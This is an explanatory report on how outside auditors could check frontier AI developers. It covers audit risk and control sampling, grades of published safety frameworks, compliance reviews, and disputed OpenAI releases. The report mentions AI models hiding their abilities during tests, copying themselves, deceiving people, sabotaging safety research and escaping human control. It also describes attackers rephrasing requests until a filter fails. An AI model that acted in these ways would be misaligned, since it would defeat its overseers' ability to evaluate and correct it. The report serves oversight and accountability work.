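To apply the equation to an AI developer, the auditor needs a claim that could be wrong, such as "this model gives an untrained person no substantial help in making a pathogen". Inherent risk is the chance that the claim would be seriously wrong if nobody at the developer reviewed it. Control risk is the chance that the developer's own reviewers and repeat tests would fail to catch the mistake, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. An audit risk of 5% is a 5% chance that the auditor endorses a wrong claim, not a 5% chance of an attack, since a claim can be wrong without an attack following.

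### Why the equation does not measure risk

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* sets out a version of the equation with detection risk split in two, and cautions that it is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every factor. Some auditors find it useful for planning. The percentages are judgements. An auditor who sets control risk at 50% believes the controls would catch about half of all material errors, but has not usually counted the errors. A colleague who set it at 30% would allow detection risk of almost 17% instead of 10%.

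In practice, auditors set inherent risk or control risk at 100% when they choose to draw no assurance from that component. The figure makes no sense as a measurement, because if both risks really were 100%, the accounts would certainly contain a material error that the company had missed, and an auditor who found nothing would know only that they had missed it too.

Another problem is that the equation gives the risk before the auditor tests anything, whereas readers of a clean audit report want to know how likely that report is to be wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an error has got past the company's controls, and the auditor's procedures miss 10% of such errors. The equation gives an audit risk of 5%. In 100 audits like this, 50 companies have an error, and the auditor finds 45 and misses 5. The auditor issues clean reports to those 5 companies and to the 50 with no error, so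 5 of the 55 clean reports, or about 9%, are wrong.

The multiplication also works only if detection risk means the chance that the auditor misses an error that the company's controls have missed. Such errors may be unusually hard to find. Suppose an AI developer's reviewers miss 20% of serious mistakes in its risk assessments, and the auditor's tests miss 25% of serious mistakes in general. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance that both miss a serious mistake. But if both test biological knowledge with the same set of questions, and none of the questions cover fixing a failed experiment, both will miss any mistake that this gap causes. If the auditor misses 80% of the mistakes that the developer missed, the chance that both miss a serious mistake is actually 16%.

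An auditor can reduce this problem by using different methods from the developer's. Repeating the developer's test may catch careless mistakes in running it, but can't show that the developer chose the wrong test.

### How many items to test

To lower control risk, an auditor often samples occasions when staff should have used a control and checks whether they did. The sample size depends on the failure rate the auditor will tolerate.

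Call that rate p. If the control fails at exactly this rate, the chance that one randomly chosen item shows no failure is 1 − p. The chance that n items all show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be no more than 5%, so that a control this bad would seldom produce a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For a 5% failure rate, n must be at least 58.4, so the auditor needs to test 59 items. A control that fails 5% of the time would then have a 4.8% chance of passing. The PCAOB gives a similar example, in which an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the failure rate is unlikely to exceed 5%.

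| Failure rate to rule out | Items needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For low failure rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer. An auditor who finds one failure needs 93 items instead of 59 to rule out a 5% rate. A table from an American accounting guide, reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, shows the same effect for larger samples. If none of 300 items fails, the auditor can put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.0%. One failure raises the limit to 1.6%, and the auditor then needs a sample of about 500 to bring it back to 1.0%.

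Even when a sample contains no failures, there may be many outside it. Suppose a developer's monitor flagged 10,000 conversations in six months, and the auditor checked 59 and found that an analyst had read each one. The analysts could still have left nearly 500 unread. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the conversations contained. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable failure rate of 5% or less when the auditor wants to rely heavily on a control, but its guidance is for financial records, where a missing approval often does no harm because the payment was proper anyway.

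The sample must also come from the right population. Every item needs a chance of being selected, and the selection should ideally cover the whole period under audit. If a record is missing and the auditor has no other way to check the item, the item ordinarily counts as a failure. The PCAOB warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for sales missing from a company's books, auditors start with its shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears as a sale.

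Likewise, an auditor who samples flagged conversations learns whether analysts read the flags, but not whether the monitor missed anything dangerous. A random sample of all conversations could include the missed ones, but dangerous requests are so rare that a sample of 59 would probably contain none. The auditor could instead submit dangerous requests and see how many the monitor flags.

Some controls operate too rarely to sample. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days, or three or four a year, so an auditor of release decisions should examine all of them. According to the PCAOB, sampling also generally does not suit controls that leave no documents or that depend mainly on assigning certain duties to different people.

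Sampling has a more basic weakness when someone is trying to defeat the control. The calculation treats each item as a random draw, but a person who wants help with a weapon tries one phrasing after another until something works, then uses it repeatedly and may tell others. A filter could block all 59 of an auditor's randomly chosen requests and still fail every time against one particular phrasing. Sampling can show that the filter was on and working throughout the year, but the auditor needs skilled people to try to get past it to learn how well it resists attack.

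### Three ways to audit an estimate

Auditors use sampling to check events that have already happened, but a developer's risk assessment is mostly about events that might happen. Its closest equivalent in financial accounts is an accounting estimate, a figure for something the company cannot yet know. For example, banks estimate how many of their loans will go unpaid, and manufacturers estimate what warranty repairs will cost.

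The international standard for auditing these figures is ISA 540 (Revised), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) approved in 2018. The board wanted auditors to take a more independent and challenging attitude to management's figures, according to its *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*. It began asking for views on the standard's benefits and difficulties in its *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026).

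According to a summary in *ISA 540 (Revised)*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), an auditor must check management's accounting estimate in at least one of three ways: looking at events after the estimate, testing how management made it, or making a separate estimate.

Consider a manufacturer that sold 10,000 heaters and expects 2% of them to need a repair costing $150. It records a warranty cost of $30,000. The auditor can:

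- count the repairs that customers have claimed by the date of the audit report;
- test management's method, assumptions and data, and perhaps discover that the 2% came from an older and simpler heater;
- use failure rates from similar products, say 2% to 4%, to produce a range of $30,000 to $60,000.

Whichever approach they choose, auditors must not design their work to favour evidence that supports management's figure or to exclude evidence against it. In the heater example, an auditor who asked only for satisfied customers' reviews would break this rule. ISA 540 also requires auditors to compare earlier estimates with the actual outcomes and to look for signs of bias, such as a series of judgements that all increase the company's profit.

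An auditor can try all three approaches on an AI developer's risk assessment. Later events can show whether the assessment's narrower predictions were right. If the developer expected users to need months to get past a filter and they did it in a week, the prediction was wrong. But later events are very weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. By the sampling formula, three years without one would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 63%, and no developer would claim that a risk close to that size was acceptable.

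Testing management's method is more promising. The auditor can check whether the developer tested the model it was going to release, gave it the tools that a determined user would have, and reported the tests that went badly. The auditor can also ask what evidence supports the developer's assumptions and how the conclusion would change without them. For example, a developer might assume that a person with no laboratory training would fail at practical steps even with good written advice. METR tests estimates in this way when it reviews developers' risk reports.

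To make a separate estimate, the auditor could run different capability tests or ask specialists to judge the risk themselves, but the resulting range may be too wide to use. Suppose the developer puts the yearly chance of a model contributing to a major attack at 1 in 10,000 and considers anything below 1 in 1,000 acceptable. If the specialists' estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, that range includes the developer's figure, but it also includes risks up to ten times the developer's limit, so the auditor has not confirmed that the risk is acceptable. Under ISA 540, an auditor's range may include only amounts that are reasonable and supported by the evidence, so the auditor would try to narrow the range and, if that failed, report how uncertain the estimate was.

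### When outside auditors use internal auditors' work

A company's internal auditors may already have tested many of the controls that its outside auditor would test. Under another international standard, ISA 610, the outside auditor may use their work only if it meets three conditions. Internal audit must have enough standing in the organisation, and suitable policies, to be objective. Its staff must be competent, and they must work in a systematic and disciplined way that includes quality control.

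Even when internal audit meets all the conditions, the outside auditor makes every significant judgement and bears sole responsibility for the opinion. The outside auditor uses less of the internal auditors' work where it calls for more judgement or where the risk of a material error is higher, and must repeat some of the work they do use. Checking which releases have a signature takes little judgement, so an outside auditor might accept most of an internal audit team's results after rechecking a few. The outside auditor would do most of the work of deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough for a dangerous model, because that takes a great deal of judgement.

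These conditions will matter for audits under the White House accord. If a signatory's internal team is an internal audit function that reports to the board, the external auditor could apply the tests in ISA 610. A team that evaluates models and reports to the executive in charge of releasing them would not qualify, however skilled it was. Its results would be management's evidence, so the external auditor would have to test them.

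### What carries over to AI risk

Auditors can treat an AI developer's internal checks as financial auditors treat a company's, relying on them only after tests show that they work, then reducing other testing by an amount that reflects the results. Release approvals, access controls and reviews of flagged conversations resemble the controls that auditors test in other companies, and they leave similar records. As financial auditors do for significant risks, auditors should also do some direct testing of claims about severe harm at every developer, because even very mature risk management can miss an error, and the consequences of missing this kind of error are so serious.

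Other parts of the method depend on things AI auditors lack. A financial auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can write to its bank, which has its own record of the figure. No outside party holds a record of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Financial auditors also decide in advance how large an error, in money, would be material. The equivalent in a risk assessment is an error large enough to take the risk past the developer's stated limit. An auditor cannot identify such an error if the board has never set a limit.

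Evidence about controls also goes out of date faster. When a developer releases a major model every 110 days, a six-month sample can cover two models with different filters, and good results for the first do not justify assessing control risk as low for the second. The IIA tells heads of internal audit to reconsider their reliance on others periodically. At an AI developer, it would make sense to reconsider it at every major release and whenever the developer changes an important safeguard.

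The 5% target is also harder to defend, because an auditor might reasonably want a much lower chance of wrongly endorsing a claim about mass casualties. If the target were 1% and the auditor did not rely on the developer's checks, the auditor's own tests would have to catch 99 of every 100 serious errors. To show that they did, the auditor would first have to try the tests on a large collection of risk assessments already known to be wrong.

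## How do published safety frameworks score when outsiders grade them?

Published safety frameworks have scored badly. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them, the best earned 34% and the median was 18%. Outsiders grade these documents because they rarely get the evidence an auditor gets, such as meeting minutes, test records and interviews with staff. Their grades show how much a developer has promised and how clearly. The grades help an auditor judge a framework's adequacy, but they are poor evidence that the developer follows it.

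### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and her co-authors did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Five of the twelve frameworks come from the developers that the team considers the most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The other seven come from Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and four smaller developers: Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Naver in South Korea and the American start-up Magic.

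In an earlier round in 2024, SaferAI graded everything a company had published, including research papers. This time it graded only the frameworks. A research paper may describe something a company tried once, whereas a framework is a standing commitment. Large companies also publish more, which could have inflated their scores.

Each of the twelve developers received a score on each of 65 criteria, for 780 scores in total. Each score is published with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards and monitoring, and governance.

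Graders choose from seven marks: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A developer that never mentions a practice gets 0%. A structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and one with only minor gaps gets 75%. Developers get more credit for writing that they "will" do something than for writing that they "may" do it.

For example, criterion 1.1.1 measures whether a framework covers the main risks in the research literature. The checklist names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control through AI systems that do AI research on their own. A developer may leave one out if it justifies the omission well. It gets further credit for dividing loss of control into narrower risks, such as deception, and for citing the literature it used. Google DeepMind, the only developer to cover all four areas, scored 75%. So did OpenAI, which divides loss of control into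 several risks, including a model copying itself and a model hiding its abilities during tests. Anthropic scored 50% and Cohere 10%.

OpenAI's mark feeds into its total in three steps:

- Criterion 1.1.1 counts for half of "known risks". The other half is how well the developer justifies what it leaves out, on which OpenAI scored 50%. The average is 62.5%.
- Known risks make up 40% of the first dimension, the search for unknown risks 20%, and risk modelling, which means working out how a harm would come about, 40%. OpenAI scored 0% and 18% on the last two, so it gets 0.4 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18, or about 32%.
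- The four dimensions then average (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4, or about 33%.

Criterion 1.1.1 carries 5% of the total (50% of 40% of 25%). A developer whose mark on it drops from 50% to 25% loses 1.25 points overall. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, so a different judgement on this criterion could change which company comes first.

### What the scores show

The "best of peers" row gives the score a developer would get if it copied the best answer on each criterion from whichever company had it.

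| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
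| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of peers | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |
| Gap between these two | 36 points | 55 points | 33 points | 31 points | 22 points |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow governance practices, such as risk committees and internal audit, from banks and airlines, but mostly haven't. Even the highest scores for risk analysis are low, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. No developer uses both probability and severity to define how much risk it will accept. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but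 doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

Seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scores highest, with 50%. It subjects its framework to independent internal audit, but does not say whether the auditors will examine AI risks or only check procedures. A zero means only that a company has not publicly committed to using internal auditors on AI risk, though it may still have them.

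Developers promise more outside auditing. G42 scores 90% for committing to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scores 75% for promising a third-party review about once a year, although the review covers only whether staff followed procedures. But all twelve developers score zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

G42's third place should be treated with some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the authors disclose. The 54% ceiling also depends on promises that may be easier for some companies to make than for others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the leading five. Smaller developers may be ahead on those points, or they may make ambitious promises more readily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

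### What a low score means

The grading standard is borrowed from older industries and is meant to be aspirational, so a score of 34% is not like failing an exam that well-prepared students normally pass. The percentages are more useful for comparing companies or finding a particular gap in one framework than for judging whether a company is safe.

Scores based on published frameworks will be too low for a careful developer that publishes little and too high for a careless one with a well-written framework. xAI, for example, earned credit for committing to publish information about risks, yet it released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on its tests. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices that developers ought to document in public, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This defence is fair if the framework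 is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to account, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know how the company behaves.

The marks also depend on whether a commitment is present, not on its quality. A developer can score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It can also earn credit for hiring an outside auditor who knows little about AI.

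### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do, but their frameworks in less detail. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Only four of these concern safety frameworks, and the rest cover areas such as testing, present-day harms and information sharing.

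The experts used public material and companies' survey answers, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each expert gave letter grades for six domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averages these grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. By contrast, SaferAI's readers can dispute its scores line by line.

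The survey lets companies describe practices they have not published, but their answers are self-reported. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in December 2025.

Both organisations have graded the five leading developers. The table shows SaferAI's overall scores alongside the safety framework grades from the 2026 edition and the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

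| Developer | SaferAI score | Index grade for frameworks, July 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

In the latest grades, SaferAI and Stelling and colleagues both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five. They disagree on the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which are only a point apart in SaferAI's ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta more credit for explaining how harms might occur and for promising to monitor models after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for vague wording. They think Google DeepMind does better on other scorecards because those also count its safety research and its reports on individual models.

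The two organisations also treat companies without a framework differently. SaferAI leaves them out, while the Future of Life Institute's experts gave the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. The same experts gave xAI, which has a framework, a D.

The graders agree on many of the weaknesses. The institute's experts complained that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without executive approval, and they want OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. SaferAI had marked both companies down for similar reasons.

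This agreement is weaker evidence because the two gradings probably shared a source in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet from its July 2025 edition, has criteria with the same numbers and weights as SaferAI's.

The sheet also suggests how much a score can depend on the grader's judgement. It gives OpenAI 50% for covering known risks and 10% for justifying what it leaves out. In SaferAI's later study, the same two marks are 75% and 50%, which raises OpenAI's score for known risks from 30% to 63%. OpenAI had published its framework in April 2025, before either set of scores, and Stelling and colleagues mention only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised theirs during the study. Graders therefore seem to have scored the same document differently, although they may have adjusted the checklist in between.

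### The 2024 rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a broader way to grade. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their rubric has seven criteria, which graders mark from A to F with the help of 21 indicators:

- Effectiveness covers credibility (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it) and robustness (whether it allows for mistakes and surprises).
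- Adherence covers feasibility (how hard the commitments are to meet), compliance (how likely the company is to meet them) and empowerment (whether the staff responsible have enough resources and independence).
- Assurance covers transparency (whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them) and external scrutiny (whether third parties review the framework and how the company carries it out).

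Alaga and colleagues graded only imaginary frameworks, so their paper contains no ranking to compare with the other two. But grading a framework's credibility means judging directly whether it is adequate. SaferAI judges this indirectly, by checking for practices that ought to keep risk down. Alaga and colleagues stress that a framework can follow the industry's best practices and still not earn a high grade for credibility. In their example, the ideal framework might forbid training any of the most advanced models until someone could formally prove them safe.

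This directness makes the rubric harder to apply. Alaga and colleagues accept that different graders may give different marks, and that a company can learn from the criteria what to improve but not how. SaferAI's narrower criteria are easier to act on. SaferAI expects a framework that does well on them to do well on broader rubrics too, but offers no test of this.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use their rubric. Researchers can survey experts, preferably more than 20, or hold a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and then grade again. An auditor with access to confidential information can also apply the rubric, interview key staff and watch safety tests. Alaga and colleagues think this access would be particularly useful for grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Someone who grades only public documents therefore has weak evidence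 for four of the seven criteria.

They also advise against a single overall grade, because high marks can hide a serious weakness. For anyone who needs one figure, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Suppose framework A scores 10% for effectiveness and 90% for each of the others, while framework B scores 50% for all three. A has the higher average, at 63%, but multiplying the scores gives A 8% and B 12.5%.

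The suggested formula also gives each category a weight, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they multiply every framework's result by the same amount. A grader who wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to square its score or raise it to some other power.

### Frameworks that have changed since

SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which has since been replaced. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development regardless of what competitors do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. By July 8, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have updated their frameworks too, so SaferAI's scores for those companies may also apply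 to earlier versions.

The July 2026 index is therefore a better guide to the current documents. Four of the five leading developers earned a higher grade for their frameworks than a year before, but the experts found that the same four had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The grades probably rose partly because companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which gave the experts more to credit. The experts also set their own weights, so some of the rise may come from how they graded.

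Companies have an argument for making pauses conditional. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful developer if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that if developers measure their risk against their competitors', one company's lower standards make it easier for the rest to lower theirs.

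Dropping a pause commitment would barely change a developer's score under SaferAI's grading system. The pausing criterion makes up 3.25% of the total (20% of 65% of 25%), and Anthropic's old policy scored 50% on it. If Anthropic's new policy scored zero on that criterion and the same on all others, its total would fall by 1.6 points to about 33%.

Smaller edits can matter more to an auditor. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that oversaw safety decisions, but its 2025 revision mentions only an "appropriate governance function". An auditor could have asked each council for its minutes, but now must first ask the company who made the decision.

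## How can an auditor check that a developer follows its framework?

An auditor can restate each promise in the framework as a claim that can be checked against records, then examine those records inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls this a compliance review when an outsider does it. It leaves the question of whether the framework is good enough to a separate adequacy review.

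Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make developers keep more of their promises, partly because employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers. Some developers decide how much risk to accept by looking at what others have released, and a review could give them evidence of whether a rival is taking the precautions it claims.

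### Six choices

A developer that commissions a review has to decide who does it, what the reviewer may see, how to judge compliance, what to publish, what happens after a bad finding, and when reviews take place.

The reviewer could be a large accounting firm, an AI evaluation firm, a consultancy, an AI audit firm, a security firm or a law firm. The "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know compliance work and are used to handling confidential information, but they know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models well but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues compared the options. A developer can hire both, with the accountants in charge and the evaluators as subcontractors.

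A reviewer that does other business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, has a reason to be lenient. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that outsiders who work inside a developer should have no other significant business with it.

Homewood and colleagues sort the information that a reviewer might see into four kinds:

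- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural information, such as process documents and approval emails, shows how staff are supposed to carry out those intentions.
- Operational information, such as interviews and walkthroughs of a task from start to finish, shows what staff do in practice.
- Technical information, such as test results and system logs, shows how models and safeguards behave.

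Technical information gives the strongest evidence but does the most damage if it leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce the danger by logging every file the reviewer opens and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised reading room.

Interviews are useful only if staff speak freely. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. Homewood and colleagues recommend interviewing staff privately,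 protecting whistleblowers, and telling staff clearly what their confidentiality agreements allow them to say.

An auditor can grade the developer's compliance with each sentence of its framework. This takes little effort, but two auditors may read the same sentence differently. Alternatively, the developer can list controls for each promise, and the auditor can mark each control as present or absent. In one example, the developer promises to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. The controls include two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of how the model could cause harm, and a meeting after each release.

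The company could also describe several levels of maturity for each process and set a target, often level 3. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, because a company needs only one of those levels to comply.

They combine the six choices into three versions of a review.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
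| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Test of compliance | The framework's own text | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | The company says that a review took place | The public gets the overall result, and key outsiders get a summary | The public gets a summary, and key outsiders get detailed results |
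| Effect of a bad finding | No delay | The company delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas | The same, for more areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two versions for a first review. But outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version. An accounting firm would read minutes and organisation charts and judge the company against its vague promises as written. The company could choose to be reviewed at a time when it would look good, and it would be left to announce that the review had happened. From 2028, Illinois's new law will rule out this version for large developers by requiring a yearly audit and a published summary.

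If a company releases three or four major models a year, even a yearly review will come after many of them have been in use for months. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by a release or a serious incident. If staff behave better when they expect a reviewer, this timing makes them careful when it matters most, but companies are likely to resist it because a review could delay a launch.

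### Testing one commitment

An auditor can test whether OpenAI keeps a promise it made in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI says it will evaluate models covered by the framework before deployment to find out whether they may have reached a new risk tier. It compares the results with performance levels it set in advance. The tiers run from 1 to 3. For example, a model reaches tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

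An auditor could break the promise into four criteria.

| What must be true | Records and interviews | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested every covered model. | Deployment logs and the list of evaluations; an interview with the engineer who runs releases | A covered model went out with no evaluations. |
| The tests came before deployment. | Time stamps for the test runs and for the first use by customers | Customers had access before the tests finished. |
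| OpenAI set the levels in advance. | Every dated version of the test plan; an interview with the head of evaluations | Someone set or moved a level after seeing the results. |
| The tests covered the model that OpenAI deployed. | Identifiers of the tested and released model files; training logs | OpenAI tested only an earlier version, then trained the model further in ways that could change its abilities. |

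The auditor should use the deployment logs, not the safety team's files, to list the models, because a model that skipped testing might never appear in those files. The auditor can then separately ask the engineer, the head of evaluations and a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to describe how one release happened. If their accounts differ from each other or from the time stamps, the auditor asks why.

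Suppose the test plan, dated January, lists a score of 60% on a biology test as a possible sign of tier 2. A new model scores 62% on March 3. On March 8 the advisory group writes that the model has not reached tier 2, because ten faulty questions inflated the score. Customers get access on March 10. OpenAI has kept this promise even if the group was wrong, because the framework allows a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The auditor would record compliance and report any doubts about the group's reasoning separately. But if the plan's history shows that someone raised the level from 60% to 65% on March 4, OpenAI has broken its promise to set levels in advance.

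OpenAI also promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The auditor can ask for this document for each model, check that it existed before deployment, and see whether any of the conditions has since occurred.

Some gaps in the records would not breach the framework. OpenAI writes that monitoring after release may deal with harmful manipulation, such as election interference, better than testing before release. So before treating a missing test for manipulation as a failure, the auditor has to check whether OpenAI promised one.

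The auditor should examine every major release, because there are too few to sample. OpenAI had only three between June and September 2026.

The auditor must also establish which rules applied on each date. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, a separate and older policy, in August 2026. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish a material change to the newer framework. An outsider could therefore judge a release against a rule the company had already replaced, so the auditor needs the dated internal versions.

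### When the wording is "as appropriate"

OpenAI writes in the same framework that it estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". If OpenAI releases a model without assigning any tiers, an auditor cannot call this a breach unless they know when tiers are appropriate.

The auditor would first ask whether an internal document defines when tiers are appropriate. If staff have written, for example, that tiers are appropriate for every model more capable than the last, the auditor can test the release against that definition. If no definition exists, the auditor can still check whether someone with the authority to decide considered the question before release, recorded a reason, and treated similar models the same way.

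If there is no record of any of this, the auditor should report that they could not determine compliance. Homewood and colleagues expect reviewers to reach this finding for some promises, and suggest that they list the ones that need a clearer definition. The auditor should also report how many promises had this finding. Otherwise, a developer that made ten vague promises and one precise promise, and kept the precise one, could claim that the review found no breaches.

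Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then rules. For example, OpenAI could write that if a model exceeds the set level on any test, the Safety Advisory Group will assign a tier and publish it before release. Releasing such a model without a published tier would then breach the framework.

OpenAI has since added more steps that an auditor could check. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. Each review should leave a dated record. But the document also says that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so an auditor who found that the group had not seen a decision would again have no clear breach to report.

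### Alleged breaches at OpenAI

Critics accused OpenAI several times in 2026 of failing to follow its own frameworks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that month that the Preparedness Framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

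According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts had not found this ability in the model. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

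An auditor could look for evidence of how staff understood the rule before the launch. If staff treated autonomy as a condition in earlier emails or test plans, OpenAI's reply would be much stronger. If nobody mentioned that condition until the model was ready, it would look as though the company had changed the rule to fit the release.

In July Calvin raised a different concern, telling Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to have met the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the company must add safeguards before continuing development. OpenAI first gave a model that rating on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the level. To assess Calvin's concern, an auditor would find out when staff first had evidence that the internal model might be at that level, when the required safeguards were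 ready, and whether development continued in between.

In September, the Midas Project made another allegation, about the risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It said OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group was particularly concerned that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model.

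OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fitted legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

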